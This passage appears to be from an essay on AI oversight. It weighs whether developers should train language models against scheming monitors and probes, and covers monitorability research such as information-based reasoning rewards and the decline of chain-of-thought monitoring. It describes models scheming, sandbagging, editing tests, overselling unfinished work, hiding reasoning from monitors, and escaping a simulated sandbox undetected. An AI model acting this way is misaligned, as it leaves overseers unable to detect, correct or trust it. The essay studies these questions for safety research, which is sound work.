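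To apply the condition, a developer could estimate W by running the monitor on several versions of a model trained in roughly the same way, such as rejected release candidates, and counting how many it flags as schemers. The monitor can't be used to estimate S, so the developer has to assume an upper limit for it.

Estimating R is harder still. The developer could build several monitors with unrelated weaknesses, train against some and use the others to check the effect. One commenter doubted that anyone could currently build enough unrelated monitors, and the results might not carry over to untested situations. The same commenter's main objection was that training against a monitor destroys its value as a measuring instrument, and that developers don't have enough good alternatives. A developer would also be tempted to declare success, since the monitor used in training would show a clean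 result whether or not the model had improved.

One participant in the same discussion defended training against the monitor when failures are frequent and each does little damage, as with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A developer learns little from seeing the same failure repeatedly, and a model that didn't sandbag would be more useful for safety research. This exception is sensible because frequent failures also give the developer enough cases to check by other means whether training has worked.

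Another objection is that researchers can build and study a detectable schemer, but by definition can't confirm that they have built an undetectable one. In practice, they would have to study cases near the boundary of detectability and improve their monitors gradually. If a model has to become a detectable schemer before it can become an undetectable one, the detectable stage is also a chance to stop and change the training, and a penalty might waste that chance.

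### What rejecting outputs leaves in the model

Rejecting outputs doesn't help when someone runs the model without the monitor, as a thief with a copy of the weights could. In the running example, the thief would get all 100 bad outputs in every 10,000. Of the available responses, only training could reduce that number.

Refusing flagged outputs already keeps 90 of the 100 bad outputs from reaching users. If the monitor caught none of the bad outputs that remained after training, training would have to remove more than 90% of them before users were better off. A much smaller reduction would be enough if the monitor kept working, because the developer could train the model and then refuse whatever the monitor still flagged.

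Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, argues that training on an imperfect signal is normal. Developers can't specify good behaviour exactly, so all training rewards some proxy for it. Developers usually accept training pressure on a model's behaviour, discourage it on the chain of thought and mostly ignore activations. Nanda sees no principled reason to draw the line there. Some things may also be easier to specify using activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

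Ordinary alignment training supports part of this argument. In the original version of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own bad answers according to written principles, then learns to imitate the revisions. A later stage uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These training signals are all proxies, but models trained with such methods are mostly helpful and honest.

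But the remaining faults include overselling unfinished work, playing down problems and cheating on long tasks. A judge who sees only a polished result would easily miss these, so they are roughly what one would expect from training on a judge's approval. Current models are therefore evidence that training on proxies can produce mostly good behaviour, and that some of the remaining bad behaviour is the kind that proxies detect poorly.

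Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that what matters is whether the developer still has a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can check the chain of thought for hidden intentions. If training has also put pressure on the chain of thought, the developer may still find something in the activations. But if the developer trains directly on activations and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, it may only have stopped showing up there, and the developer has nothing deeper to check. Schoen also expected companies to adopt any useful technique until somebody proved that it caused obfuscation, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

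Nanda answered that activations can support many detectors, which need not all fail together. If simple linear probes stop working, more complex ones might still work, and so might a probe for a different concept. Nanda thought independent researchers could easily show that a technique causes obfuscation. But to justify avoiding the technique, they would also have to show that it fails at its purpose or breaks something useful. Nanda thought researchers had not yet shown that activations were important for much beyond detecting misuse.

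That last point is now weaker. Goodfire's probes have since caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, so developers have more to lose if training makes probes unreliable. Wong and colleagues' results partly support each side. Probes on other layers still worked fairly well after training against one probe, while held-out judges lost much of their accuracy. Schoen's requirement is therefore the right one, and Nanda is right that it needn't rule out all training on activations. A developer has to test a reserve monitor for shared failures before relying on it.

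### Training that spares the monitor

One compromise is to train against a probe whose weights are frozen, then fit a new probe to the finished model for evaluation. Nanda expects this to work fairly well. The model may learn to avoid the frozen probe, but a new one may still detect the same information if the model represents it differently. Nanda is more worried about refitting the training probe regularly, say every 100 steps. Refitting would probably make the penalty more effective, but it would also push the model to stop representing the information in any form a probe could detect.

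Developers can also train against several different monitors at once. In an Anthropic experiment summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a model trained against either of two monitors found ways around it, but when the model was trained against both, its reasoning did not help it evade them. However, using more monitors in training leaves fewer for evaluation. The best split depends on which monitors make the same mistakes, which developers rarely know in advance.

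A developer can also respond to a flag by changing the training environment instead of the reward. If a model cheats by editing its tests, the developer can make the tests impossible to edit. This is usually the best first response to reward hacking, because the model can no longer earn reward from that cheat, whether or not the monitor would have noticed it. However, it works only when somebody can identify the loophole, and it can't correct a general tendency to look for others.

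Where closing the loophole isn't enough, a judge could describe the misbehaviour in general terms and turn the description into a principle for the model to learn. For example, if a model edited a test, it could be trained on the principle that it should report a problem it can't solve. In a related proposal, the model sees how its attempt was graded and reflects on how it could have served the user better. A copy of the model that can see this reflection then writes a better response, which the original learns to imitate. Both methods give the model a good example to follow, whereas a penalty only marks an attempt as bad. This might help them generalise better, but that is still mostly a hypothesis. The examples also come disproportionately from failures that the monitor can detect.

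The decision also depends on the kind of failure. The same essay is more favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking than to training away scheming, and recommends that developers generally not deploy a model they have caught scheming. This fits the condition on R, because undetected ordinary cheating results in a bad piece of code, while an undetected schemer could do far more damage. The developer therefore needs much better evidence that training has removed scheming.

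Some training on reasoning may be worthwhile even when it has known drawbacks. Process supervision, for example, rewards good steps in a model's reasoning as well as good final answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, notes that this could turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the chain of thought harder to monitor.

### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the output

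Anwar and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by training for monitorability without using a monitor. Their method, which repaired the deliberately damaged coding model described earlier, rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The reward uses no labels or monitor verdicts, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade.

Suppose a model writes 16 pieces of reasoning for one prompt. One output has a probability of 20% after its own reasoning and 1% after each of the other 15. The average is about 2.2%, and the logarithm of 20% divided by that average is 2.2 nats. If the output were equally likely after all 16, the reasoning would reveal nothing about it and would earn zero. (The actual reward also divides by the length of the output.)

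The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning by giving the same reward to every piece above a cutoff. This matters for safety because a high average could hide a few cases in which the reasoning reveals nothing. The reward for information affects only how the model writes its reasoning, while the penalty for changing what follows from that reasoning applies only to the output.

More information about the output doesn't have to be the information that a monitor needs. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* makes this precise. If Y is a property of the output, such as whether it cheats, then

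I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The left side is how much the reasoning Z reveals about the output O for a given prompt X, which is what the training rewards. The right side splits this into what the reasoning reveals about cheating and what it reveals about everything else. A model could earn more reward by describing the layout of its code in detail while saying no more about whether it cheats. Real training is not guaranteed to only add information to the reasoning. If it did only add information, monitoring could not get worse for any property and would have to improve for at least one.

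At worst, a model could copy its answer into its reasoning. With 16 samples, the reward it could gain by doing so is capped at ln 16, or about 2.8 nats. The copy would also give a monitor no information beyond what is already in the answer.

On science questions, the method restored 56% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost when trained for brevity, and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 24% of the loss on a set of competition mathematics problems that the model wasn't trained on. The model that had learned concealment from invented documents also became easier to monitor.

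The method also helped undamaged models, making monitors and activation probes better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. Anwar and colleagues also checked for the risk that the training might teach a model to control what its reasoning reveals. They found no meaningful increase in that ability on the science questions after adjusting for the length of the reasoning, but they acknowledge that no training objective can rule out the risk.

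This is the most promising of the compromises, since it improves the monitor's evidence instead of degrading it. But it doesn't replace correcting the model's behaviour. A model that cheats and admits it gets the same reward as one that stops cheating, and the monitor still missed most of the cheats in the repaired coding model. Earlier attempts to reward models directly for being easy for a monitor to judge brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

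### Monitors that weaken anyway

The case for leaving a monitor out of training assumes that the monitor will then stay useful. Until recently, that was a reasonable assumption about the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor, and that models struggled to control what they wrote in it.

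By November 2026, the outlook was worse. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examined how much OpenAI's models could do without written reasoning, and how well they could control the reasoning they did write. A model that doesn't need written reasoning can leave a monitor with nothing to read, and one that controls its reasoning can leave out the incriminating part.

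Models could do more without written reasoning when their base model, trained only to predict text, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that the chain of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

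None of these causes requires a penalty from a monitor. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of language model development, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that it consistently increases what models can do without written reasoning. The post calls on all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought already contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

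The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) had predicted in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight of AI would probably weaken without effective countermeasures. Taylor and colleagues now report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to institute figures reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

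Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. This was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't measure how often models do it without instructions.

In another test, a model tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to restrict what it could reach, while a monitor had access only to the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

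A developer can therefore follow a strict rule against training on the chain of thought and still lose much of the monitor's value within a few generations of models. This weakens the argument for saving a monitor indefinitely, since its evidence may become less useful. It also makes other sources of evidence more urgent, including probes and training that makes reasoning more informative.

A monitor's decline is not a good reason to start training against it. Suppose the monitor in the worked example weakened until it caught only half the schemers it used to, so that W fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and S rose from 0.1 to 0.2. The required R would fall from 1.29 to 1.14, which makes training look easier to justify. But undetectable schemers would already be twice as common, and a model has more ways to satisfy a weaker monitor without improving, so the actual R would probably fall too. If a developer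 is going to train against a monitor, the best time is while it still catches nearly everything and an independent monitor can check the result.
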